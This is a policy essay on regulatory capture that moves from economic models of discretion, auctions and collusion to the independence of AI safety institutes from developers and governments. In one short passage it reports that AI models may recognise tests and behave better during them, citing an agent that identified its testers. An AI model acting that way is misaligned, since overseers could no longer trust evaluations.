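Japan and the United States responded to their disasters mainly by changing who regulates. A legislature that fears capture can also give the regulator less discretion. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company will pay less to influence the regulator's report if less depends on it, which is why the threat of capture led to weaker incentives for the gas company. At the extreme, this reasoning supports a flat rule that ignores the agency's findings. But if agencies err mainly from ignorance or fear, such a rule discards whatever honest officials know without addressing the cause of the errors.

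### When a flat rule does better

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 plants could each install a filter for $4 million. The filter would prevent $10 million of harm at each of 40 dirty plants but only $1 million at each of the other 60. The legislature can't tell which plants are which. If it orders filters everywhere, it wastes $3 million at each of the 60 cleaner plants, or $180 million in total.

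An honest agency that knows which plants are dirty would order filters for those 40 and waste nothing. A captured agency would exempt every plant, which gives up a net benefit of $6 million at each of the 40 dirty ones, or $240 million in total. If p is the probability that the agency is captured, leaving the decision to the agency loses $240p million on average. The flat rule loses $180 million, so it is better only if p is above 75 percent.

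The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions. Losses are in millions of dollars, compared with perfect decisions.

| Situation | Best flat rule | Honest agency | Captured agency | Flat rule is better if the probability of capture exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 180 | 0 | 240 | 75% |
| Honest agency misjudges a fifth of the plants | 180 | 84 | 240 | 62% |
| Each dirty plant does $22 million of harm | 180 | 0 | 720 | 25% |
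| Only 10 plants are dirty | 60 | 0 | 60 | Never |

A flat rule is most attractive when wrongly sparing a plant does great harm. In the last row, the best flat rule is to order no filters. A captured agency would also order none, so the legislature loses nothing by letting the agency decide.

### Auctions that ignore quality

Governments face a similar choice when they buy something and care about more than its price. Laffont and Tirole's *Auction Design and Favoritism* (working paper 1989, journal article 1991) studies two companies bidding for one contract. Each company knows its own costs. An agency may learn which company would do the better job, but the government cannot observe this.

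Even if the agency is honest, the government should give quality less weight than it seems to deserve. In the gas example, the two possible cost levels are $20 million apart, and each dollar of public money costs society $1.30. A government that knew both bidders' costs would choose the better but more expensive company if its extra quality was worth more than $26 million. If only the companies know their costs, Laffont and Tirole's formula raises that figure to about $30 million, because low-cost companies have more reason to pose as high-cost ones when high-cost companies win more often.

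If the agency can collude with either bidder, the best auction depends on what kind of evidence the agency has. When it has only an opinion that nobody can check, the government should ignore that opinion and treat the bidders identically. This result can fail if the agency benefits from good quality, since it then has its own reason to tell the truth. When the agency has evidence that it can hide but not fake, the government should pay for the evidence if the bidders differ greatly in quality. If the difference is small, it should pay the agency a flat salary and treat the bidders almost alike.

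Sometimes an agency can trade favors with only one bidder, as a national government might with a domestic company. When Laffont and Tirole wrote, domestic companies were winning more than 95 percent of government contracts in most European countries. They propose choosing the foreign company when costs are equal, unless the agency can document that the domestic one is better. In their model this does no harm, because without evidence about quality the two companies are equally good choices. They suspect that the result is less robust if costs can take many values, since exact ties would then be rare.

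Some real procedures resemble these solutions. Under one French procedure, the lowest bidder won regardless of quality. An American defense official who passed over the lowest bidder had to write a full justification and could expect a protest. But Laffont and Tirole cite the view that officials choose on price because Congress is watching them and that choice looks safe. Fear of blame could therefore produce the same pattern as a precaution against collusion.

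Rules can also leave more discretion than they appear to. When many American states required electric utilities to buy power through competitive bidding, the utilities published scoring systems in advance, but a utility that chose its own weights could still favor a supplier. Virginia Power gave economic factors 70 percent of the weight, while Boston Edison gave price only 25 percent.

### A quota that politicians can't adjust

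The same argument applies to elected politicians. In *Toward a Political Theory of the Emergence of Environmental Incentive Regulation*, Boyer and Laffont (1999) ask when a constitution should impose a crude pollution quota instead of letting politicians design a more sophisticated policy.

In their model, the state pays a company to reduce its pollution, and only the company knows whether this is cheap or expensive. A low-cost company therefore earns an information rent, which grows with how much the state requires a high-cost company to clean up. Some voters share in the company's profits and others don't, and each group is in power half the time.

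Voters who share the profits demand too much cleaning from a high-cost company, because this increases the rent that a low-cost company can earn, while voters who don't share the profits demand too little. A single quota prevents both distortions, but it requires the same amount of cleaning from every company, whatever its costs.

Let ν be the probability that cleaning is cheap, α the share of voters in the ruling majority, and λ the cost of public funds. When the two possible costs are close together, Boyer and Laffont's condition for the quota to do better can be written as

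(1 + λ − ν)² < ν·[1 − (α − ½)/α²]

When λ is 0.3 and a bare majority is in power, the quota does better if ν is above about 0.56. With a 60 percent majority, the threshold rises to 0.63, because a larger majority's interests are closer to those of the whole public. If λ is 1, as it might be in a country where taxes are very costly to collect, the quota never does better.

Elections can strengthen the case for either discretion or the quota. If voters punish a majority that favors itself too much, it will favor itself less and should get more discretion. If companies and environmental groups spend part of their rents on campaigns, politicians have more reason to create rents for their supporters, which strengthens the case for the quota.

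The model assumes that somebody disinterested writes the constitution. In practice, legislators may set the quota that is meant to limit their own discretion. An industry that can influence them needs to do so only once to get a lenient quota, which could then protect it for decades because the quota is hard to change.

### Why a legislature might tolerate some collusion

Che argued for tolerating collusion because the hope of a favor gives an official a reason to search for evidence. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, give a different reason. In their model, some auditors are honest and others would take a bribe, and their employer can't tell them apart. To deter bribery, the employer has to reward both kinds for refusing, although the honest ones would have refused anyway. Tolerating bribery saves those rewards, but the dishonest auditors make audits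 a weaker deterrent.

The gas example gives a simple version of the condition. To stop all collusion, the legislature pays $7.4 million every time an engineer proves that the pipes are good. If it pays only a flat salary, honest engineers still report the proof, while dishonest ones hide it for a trivial favor and the company keeps its rent. With d as the share of dishonest engineers and λf as the transfer cost, tolerating collusion is cheaper if

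d < 1/(1 + λf)

which is 67 percent when λf is 0.5. If only 20 percent of engineers are dishonest, society loses about $1.23 million a year by tolerating collusion and $1.63 million by preventing it.

This calculation holds d, the share of dishonest engineers, fixed. If tolerance attracts dishonest applicants, or honest engineers see colleagues profit and start to copy them, d will rise and the advantage may disappear. The argument therefore suits an agency with a strong tradition of honesty better than one already widely corrupt.

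Larger penalties for companies don't necessarily help. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) notes that a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer the auditor a larger bribe, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. The paper also compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but don't. The best contract may use external auditors at random, which gives the employer some protection without paying them to check everything.

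### Inspections in Gujarat

These models compare what an official's judgment adds with what collusion takes away, but they can't show how large either is. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) estimated the value of one kind of judgment, the choice of which plants to inspect, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments.

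The experiment raised inspections to the legal minimum at a randomly chosen set of plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants became more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards. But they complied only slightly more, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment and records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator to estimate a model of enforcement. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version of the study found that the average inspection in the treatment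 group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group, because the random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

This is good evidence against spreading inspections evenly. The threefold difference comes from a model, but the weak effect of doubling inspections comes directly from the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices were far from ideal, though still valuable.

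The study provides less evidence on whether inspectors can be trusted once they arrive. An inspector who visits the dirtiest plant ten times a year has ten opportunities to ask for a bribe. The estimates reflect whatever corruption existed in Gujarat, but they don't show how much more pollution honest inspectors would have prevented.

### Purchases in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested discretion over spending in an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 officials who bought supplies for public offices in 26 districts. Separate monitors normally had to approve these purchases. The experiment shifted some authority from the monitors to the purchasing officers and also introduced bonuses for good performance.

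Greater autonomy alone reduced prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where monitors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect unless monitors approved purchases sooner, because an officer who is waiting for approval can't do much to earn a bonus.

The result matters for the argument about rules because requiring approval shifts some discretion to the approver, who may also be slow or corrupt. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterward.

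That recommendation makes sense for purchases, because an auditor can compare prices later and the government can recover from one bad deal. It applies less well to an official who decides whether a reactor is safe to restart. The officers in Punjab also weren't regulating a powerful company that could offer all of them jobs.

### When the fear of capture helps the industry

Some people who want to limit an agency's discretion favor deregulation over a stricter rule. Moss and Carpenter write that until fairly recently deregulation was the preferred remedy for capture, and many people thought it was the only one. They accept that it is sometimes right but warn of "throwing the baby out with the bathwater."

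In the filter example, abolishing the agency and ordering no filters would lose $240 million, as much as a captured agency would lose. The owners of dirty plants would get the result they wanted without influencing anyone. Companies that want weaker regulation therefore have a reason to encourage the belief that agencies are captured, whether or not it is true. If Moss and Carpenter are right that industry now more often tries to weaken rules than to obtain them, this danger is probably greater than in Stigler's day. It helps to ask anyone who accuses an agency of capture what should replace its judgment. If the answer is filters everywhere, the accuser wants something that a captured agency would never order.

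Checks on agencies can also be biased toward leniency. If the White House reviews only proposed rules, an agency can avoid review by proposing nothing. Moss and Carpenter describe a proposal by the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz to review inaction as well. Courts can overturn a decision that rests on weak evidence, but only after someone with the right to sue brings a case.

### Where to use rules and where to use judgment

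Rules without exceptions work best when cases are similar, a lenient mistake would be disastrous, and nobody outside the agency can check its judgment. For example, a rule requiring every nuclear plant to prepare for a long loss of power would have made some plants buy equipment they never needed, but it would also have stopped Japan's regulators from excusing the whole industry based on a report that the companies wrote.

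Discretion is more useful when cases differ widely and officials know something relevant about the differences, as they did in Gujarat. It is also safer when results appear soon enough to correct mistakes. A legislature can grant discretion over only the parts of a decision that meet these conditions. For instance, inspectors could choose which plants to visit, while the law fixed the penalty for a measured violation. The regulator would keep the discretion that was valuable in Gujarat, but an inspector would have less to offer in return for a bribe after taking the measurement. A few random visits by outsiders could show whether inspectors were avoiding particular plants.

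An agency that makes many similar decisions also leaves a record that others can test for favoritism. Laffont and Tirole suggest using the law of large numbers to do this, and note that a 1976 European directive required countries to publish the share of contracts that went to domestic companies. If domestic and foreign companies were equally likely to win each of 100 contracts, domestic companies would win 65 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time.

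This method can't detect favoritism in a single large decision. Laffont and Tirole's alternative is to divide the work, as the US Air Force did when one group rated the bids, a separate official chose the winner and a council reviewed the process. This is expensive because it requires several groups with the same expertise, and it fails if they collude.

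## AI safety institutes and the companies they test

An AI safety institute tests a few models from a few companies, so outsiders can't use averages to check it for favoritism. They have to work out what a company could offer or threaten, and compare that with what the institute does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three reasons Thomas Metcalf gave for expecting capture in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These reasons fit almost every account of capture, so they don't help much in choosing a remedy.

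### Who plays which part

In Britain, the principal is the government rather than the legislature. A minister wrote in the UK government's 2025 *Letter AI Security Institute* that he had instructed UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models, regardless of who made them. Parliament has less control over the institute. In September 2026, a House of Commons committee complained in a letter published by the UK Parliament that its request for a meeting with UK AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

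The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the supervisor, and the developer (the company that builds the AI model) is the agent. UK AISI says it keeps policymakers informed and acts as an "independent technical partner to labs". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Renan Araujo et al., 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. This was still true of UK AISI in late 2026.

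A dangerous test result is hard information. If a model breaks into a simulated company network when testers ask it to, they can leave the result out of their report, but they could hardly invent such a result, because the developer could repeat the test. If the model fails, the testers have learned much less, since a more skillful tester might have got it to succeed. A report of no dangerous results is therefore as ambiguous as the gas engineer's "inconclusive".

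The result of an AI safety test may be even more ambiguous than that of a gas pipe inspection, because a model that can recognize a test might behave better during it than afterward. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, despite precautions by its staff, an AI agent running in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the agent's human operators.

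The developer's stake is what it expects to lose from a bad test result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay would cost it $200 million. If the government always delayed the release by a month after a bad result, the stake would be $200 million. If the institute can only give advice, and one bad result in ten leads to a delay, the stake is $20 million. With the transfer cost from the gas example (λf = 0.5), the most the developer could deliver to the testers falls from $133 million to $13 million. That is still far more than any tester earns, so individual testers would face temptation even at an institute that can only advise.

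### Why an honest institute might stay quiet

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A developer can therefore punish the institute by refusing to supply the next model. This is much cheaper than a lawsuit or a smear campaign, and it hurts even testers who seek no personal gain.

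A small calculation shows how strong this threat could be. Suppose the institute tests one of a company's models each year, an ordinary test is worth 1 to the public this year, and the institute values each year's test at 90 percent of the previous year's. The tests after this year's are then worth 9 in total. If publishing a damaging result adds w to the probability that the company will withdraw for good, it lowers the expected value of those later tests by 9w.

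| Added chance that the company withdraws | Value a result must have to be worth publishing |
|---|---|
| 0 (access guaranteed by law) | Any |
| 5% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.5 |

An institute that cared only about the public would publish the most serious results and withhold many others. It could still report results to ministers privately, as Laffont and Tirole's supervisor does. But ministers who can't block the release of an AI model may need public pressure to delay it, which a private report doesn't create.

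Refusing access hurts the company too, because it loses free testing by experts who have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Refusing also attracts attention. After the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked the prime minister about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

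### What each account predicts

| Account | What a developer can use | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Side contract | Well-paid jobs | Testers go easy on the company that later hires them |
| Information | Models, internal data and technical help | The institute tests what companies offer and relies on their figures |
| Shared outlook | Common careers and friendships | Testers sincerely agree with developers, even with nothing to gain |
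| Threat | Withdrawal of access | General warnings, but silence about particular companies |
| Political influence | Lobbying and campaign money | Governments keep the institute advisory |
| Reputation | Publicity for the institute's mistakes | The institute avoids claims that a company could disprove |

Several of these predictions overlap. For example, an institute might say little about individual companies because it fears losing access or because it fears being wrong in public. The evidence on jobs, money and access is more useful for some rows of the table than for others.

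### People who change sides

Staff have moved in both directions between the institutes and the companies. UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report* announced the 2024 appointment of Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who launched the British institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic.

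The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* reports that Sunak had met Anthropic once in office, at a roundtable with other companies, and that there was no suggestion he had made any decision in expectation of the job. A case from September 2026 caused more concern. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee objected to the appointment and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

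*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports ten revolving-door cases in 100 news articles about AI policy. Six were American, three British and one French. In four, an official still owned part of a company while in office, which is a clearer conflict of interest than taking a company job afterward.

None of these moves shows that anyone softened a test result. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect leniency at the American patent office because they had a million decisions to compare. An institute could record who tested which model and where each tester worked next, but with so few companies, it might take many years to learn anything from the records. Until then, the best reason for concern is that institute testers, like those patent examiners, judge their likely future employers. Pay adds to the concern, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI attracts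 excellent technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector, and many of those staff could presumably earn more by leaving.

When testers share the industry's outlook, the effects are less predictable in AI than they were in banking. Bank supervisors who thought like bankers tended to believe banks were safe. But people at AI companies disagree sharply about whether their own products are safe, and some are more alarmed than most officials. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years at more than 10 percent. A tester from a team like his might be stricter than a career civil servant.

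### Lobbying and election money

An institute that can't block anything is a poor target for lobbyists. A company would do better to lobby the politicians who decide whether to give it more power. AI companies and their backers have spent money on politics. Birhane and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. They also describe a new American political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

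This fits the prediction that companies will try to influence the principal, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. Musk also owns companies that make cars and rockets, so his donations may have had little to do with AI. Birhane and colleagues list the delay of Britain's promised AI bill among the ways governments can weaken regulation, but a government that hopes AI will bring economic growth might have delayed it without any lobbying.

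OpenAI has also called for more funding for the US center. Stigler might have seen this as an industry acquiring its own regulator. An advisory center gives a company a respectable seal of approval, and perhaps an argument that stricter laws are unnecessary. But a better-funded center would also find more problems. In the gas model, a company with good pipes loses money when an honest agency gets better at finding proof. OpenAI's request therefore suggests that it expects good results or thinks bad ones will do it little harm, but it could also sincerely want better testing, and we can't tell which from the request alone.

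### When companies withheld their models

The best evidence on access comes from September 2026. Late that month, Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), and OpenAI was also expected to withhold one. The reported reason was a request from the White House, and access resumed after 17 days.

So the institute depends on the companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer count on its privileged access. But Dal Bó and Di Tella's theory applies only when a company punishes an official for an unwelcome decision, and this company was complying with its own government's request. The episode may still have made the threat of such punishment more believable, because testers now know that a company can leave them without a model for weeks and face little more than bad publicity.

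Researchers could look for punishment by checking whether companies refuse requests mostly after UK AISI has published something damaging about them. That pattern would support the threat account. The institute could make this check possible by publishing a list of the models it asked for, the date of each request and the company's answer.

### What UK AISI has made public

We would expect a captured institute to say little in public about dangerous models. But UK AISI has published evaluations of named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it found significantly better at simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

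That counts against complete silence, but it's weaker evidence of independence than it looks. A company may not want to hide a finding that its model is powerful, because a finding that worries ministers can also impress customers. A company also wouldn't normally mind a private report on a vulnerability it can fix before release. The most telling publication would be a report that a company's safeguards don't work, issued when the company wanted to release the model anyway.

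UK AISI made its boldest public statement so far in November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), its two directors warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they were highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

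An institute that had agreed to stay silent in return for some benefit, or that badly feared losing access, would probably not have written this letter. The timing strengthens the evidence, since the companies had resumed giving it access only seven weeks earlier. The letter is hard to reconcile with a version of capture in which the companies control everything the institute says.

The warning is easier to reconcile with the calculation about access, which predicts that an institute will publish its most serious concerns and avoid trouble over smaller ones. It was about where the whole industry is heading, so no single company had much reason to retaliate. At least one company, Anthropic, was expressing similar concerns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". On the day the letter came out, he said that Anthropic would delay the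 next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The prime minister also wanted the letter published. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that he asked the institute to release it, on the day he told a parliamentary committee that he would put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies hadn't silenced UK AISI, but poor evidence of how the institute would behave if a warning embarrassed the government.

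The figures in the letter support the information account. Inc. Russia reports that the directors drew partly on data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's models led 26 percent of the company's research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the companies' internal estimates. An institute that relies mainly on the companies to learn how fast AI research is accelerating is in the position McCarty described, even if every figure is correct.

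### A regulator that can demand access

In the European Union, by comparison, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A developer can't punish the Commission by declining a test, so the calculation about honest silence mostly doesn't apply. But much more is at stake than in Britain, so the theory predicts that companies will spend more to influence the outcome. Birhane and colleagues cite reporting that the EU's technology laws, including those on AI, attract more corporate lobbying than any others. They also say that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped write, became weaker with each draft, until its protections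 for human rights were optional.

This pattern fits the prediction, but companies would lobby hard wherever the rules are most detailed, and much of the lobbying took place before the Commission could enforce anything. A few months of enforcement are too short a record to show whether the Commission goes easy on developers, though if it does, access won't be the reason.

A company's one remaining way to withdraw is to withhold its services from a jurisdiction. Birhane and colleagues note that some AI companies have done this to put pressure on regulators. It costs the company sales, so it's a more expensive threat than refusing a test, and probably a less believable one in a market as large as the EU's.

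### Two opposite warnings

Birhane and colleagues think AI companies influence regulation so extensively that governments should treat it as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, revolving doors and exaggerated claims about technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification for weaker rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

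Those numbers depend heavily on which articles they read. They drew 25 articles from a collection that researchers had made while discussing capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The labels also took a lot of judgment. When two people first labeled each article independently, they chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

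A bigger difficulty is what counts as capture. The list includes disregarding existing laws, but a company that breaks a privacy law evidently failed to get the law it wanted. Carpenter and Moss would also ask for evidence that the industry's actions moved policy away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their study is a useful catalog of tactics to look for, but it can't justify the word "emergency". The same applies to an earlier study by Kevin Wei and co-authors, who interviewed 17 experts in 2024. The experts described subtle forms of influence, such as setting the agenda and funding academics, but their impressions predate most of the events discussed here.

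In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) agrees that a central regulator would tend to defer to AI companies because they know so much more than it does, citing Laffont and Tirole. But he worries at least as much about groups that could lose income to AI, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, some of which are among the most powerful in American politics. If one agency had authority over AI in general, each of these groups could ask it for protection. A professional association might, for example, want a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with its members' work.

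Ball also doubts that AI companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, since technology companies have rarely asked for such rules in recent decades. This fits the justifications that Birhane and colleagues found, which mostly call for fewer rules. They disagree about who will capture the regulator. Birhane and colleagues expect AI companies to get the rules weakened, while Ball expects other groups to get rules that slow AI down.

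Ball's warning doesn't apply to an institute that only tests models, such as UK AISI. It can't order a human review of legal advice, so it has nothing to offer lawyers. The warning applies better to a regulator with broad powers. A legislature could reduce the risk by limiting the regulator to a few severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, in which lawyers and teachers have no special interest.

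Ball's own solution is to let several private bodies compete to certify developers. The government would license these bodies, and developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Competition would make it harder for any one group to control all the rules. But a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, and a certifier that fails too many models will lose customers. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to work very well, because even a lenient certificate would protect the developer in court.

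### What would make an institute harder to capture

The threat to withdraw access has the most direct remedy, a law requiring developers to supply their models. In the earlier table, such a law reduces the chance of withdrawal to zero, so the institute can publish anything it thinks worth publishing. According to Inc. Russia, the directors of UK AISI warned that companies now use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some models may never reach the public. A law that covered only models about to go on sale would miss models that are still used only internally.

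Besides legal access, testers need a company's engineers to answer their questions and sometimes need a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A company that resents the test can answer slowly and provide no more than the law requires. As in McCarty's model, it may also investigate its own products less. If the law allowed the government to block a release, the developer's stake in the earlier example would rise from $20 million to $200 million, and restrictions on later jobs with the tested companies would matter more.

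A duty to publish results would protect testers from a company's anger, as it protects officials from a minister's. But a company that can refuse the test has good reason to do so if it knows the institute must publish every bad result. The duty therefore makes sense only together with a right of access.

Funding is a less urgent problem in Britain. UK AISI already depends on public funds, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The US center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. With public money, an institute doesn't have to ask developers for support and can hire staff who can question a company's claims, but it still can't get a model that the company refuses to share.

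The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) argues that safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. This is difficult for an institute that calls itself a partner to the companies it tests and needs their cooperation. A practical compromise would be to separate the staff who negotiate access from those who decide what to publish, so that nobody has to criticize a company and also ask it for favors.

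The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to pool information that companies and testers now hold separately. This would make an institute less dependent on any one developer, since testers could compare a company's account with what others had found. A company would also gain less by winning over a single tester. But if companies could choose what to submit, the clearinghouse would have the same weakness as voluntary testing. After its November letter, UK AISI planned to propose standards on monitoring and on openness about automated research, but these are also voluntary. Companies already set their own limits on acceptable risk, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them.

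## AI safety institutes and the governments that own them

A law that gave an institute access to models and required it to publish its results would protect it mainly from the companies it tests. The government that owns the institute would still choose its director, set its budget and decide how much its findings count. In 2026 the Trump administration dropped a new head of the US center after four days, told the center to stop publishing model assessments, and asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. These events should show whether politicians can override a testing institute as they overrode the FDA on Plan B.

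### The US center from April to August

The Biden administration set up the center in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the center's new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and looking for weaknesses in foreign models. Congress had never written the center's duties into law, so Lutnick could change them by announcement.

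In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, but he lasted only four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models without restrictions. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that the Commerce Department picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Both accounts could be true, since Mitchell's sources didn't say why the department changed its mind.

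If the Post is right, the government turned away an expert because of his ties to a company he would have tested, which is what critics of the revolving door usually ask for. But officials worried only about a conflict of interest could have barred him from testing Anthropic's models. None of these reports suggests that his time at OpenAI counted against him.

On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In a letter to White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) noted that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a classified process to measure what models can do in cyberattacks. A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public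 reports while the government implemented the order. The center would keep testing models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The pause didn't cover Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 8, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later that month. This suits American developers, whose results stay private while the center publicizes their competitors' weaknesses. However, in Khanna (2026), the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that the center had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. American developers had no obvious reason to want those findings hidden.

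The center also had little say in the biggest decision of the summer. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreigners from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. A source told Axios that Fable had already completed the government's pre-release tests and received approval (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these tests hardly affected what happened. The department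 lifted the controls on June 30.

Unlike the judge in the Plan B dispute, outsiders can't compare what the center found about Fable 5 with what the government decided. They have only Anthropic's statement that the center's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". With its reports on hold, the center could hardly confirm or correct this in public. If an agency isn't allowed to publish, the companies it tests decide which of its findings the public hears about, and they will naturally choose the flattering ones.

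Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, gave no reason for Fall's departure. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, but the permanent post was still vacant in November.

Members of both parties objected to how the administration was running things. In June Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research as far as possible. In a letter on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, dated August 3, five Democratic senators asked which officials decide that a model is too dangerous, what standards they use and how a company can appeal. Ten days later Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the pause in publication, and the removal of a web page about the center's testing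 agreements with companies. (Khanna wrote that the White House had ousted Fall too, though other reports say only that he resigned.)

The administration finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or say whether the company took part.

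### Closer to the White House

On October 12 the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA. The same report says that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, so the White House may not have been trying to take control against his wishes.

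Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials, and it's unclear whether they were describing the October plan or a looser arrangement. An informal arrangement would be harder to check because it might leave no record of who asked for a change to a finding.

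Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit, since Fall's office had the relevant expertise in June but still had only a marginal role in the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that an isolated center gets the government to act on two of every ten dangerous findings. A center close to the White House gets action on six of every ten findings that wouldn't embarrass the president's allies, but officials suppress all those that would. The closer center does more good unless more than two-thirds of the dangerous findings are embarrassing. But if the isolated center could publish its findings, and publicity raised its success rate to four in ten, the closer center would do worse once more than a third were embarrassing.

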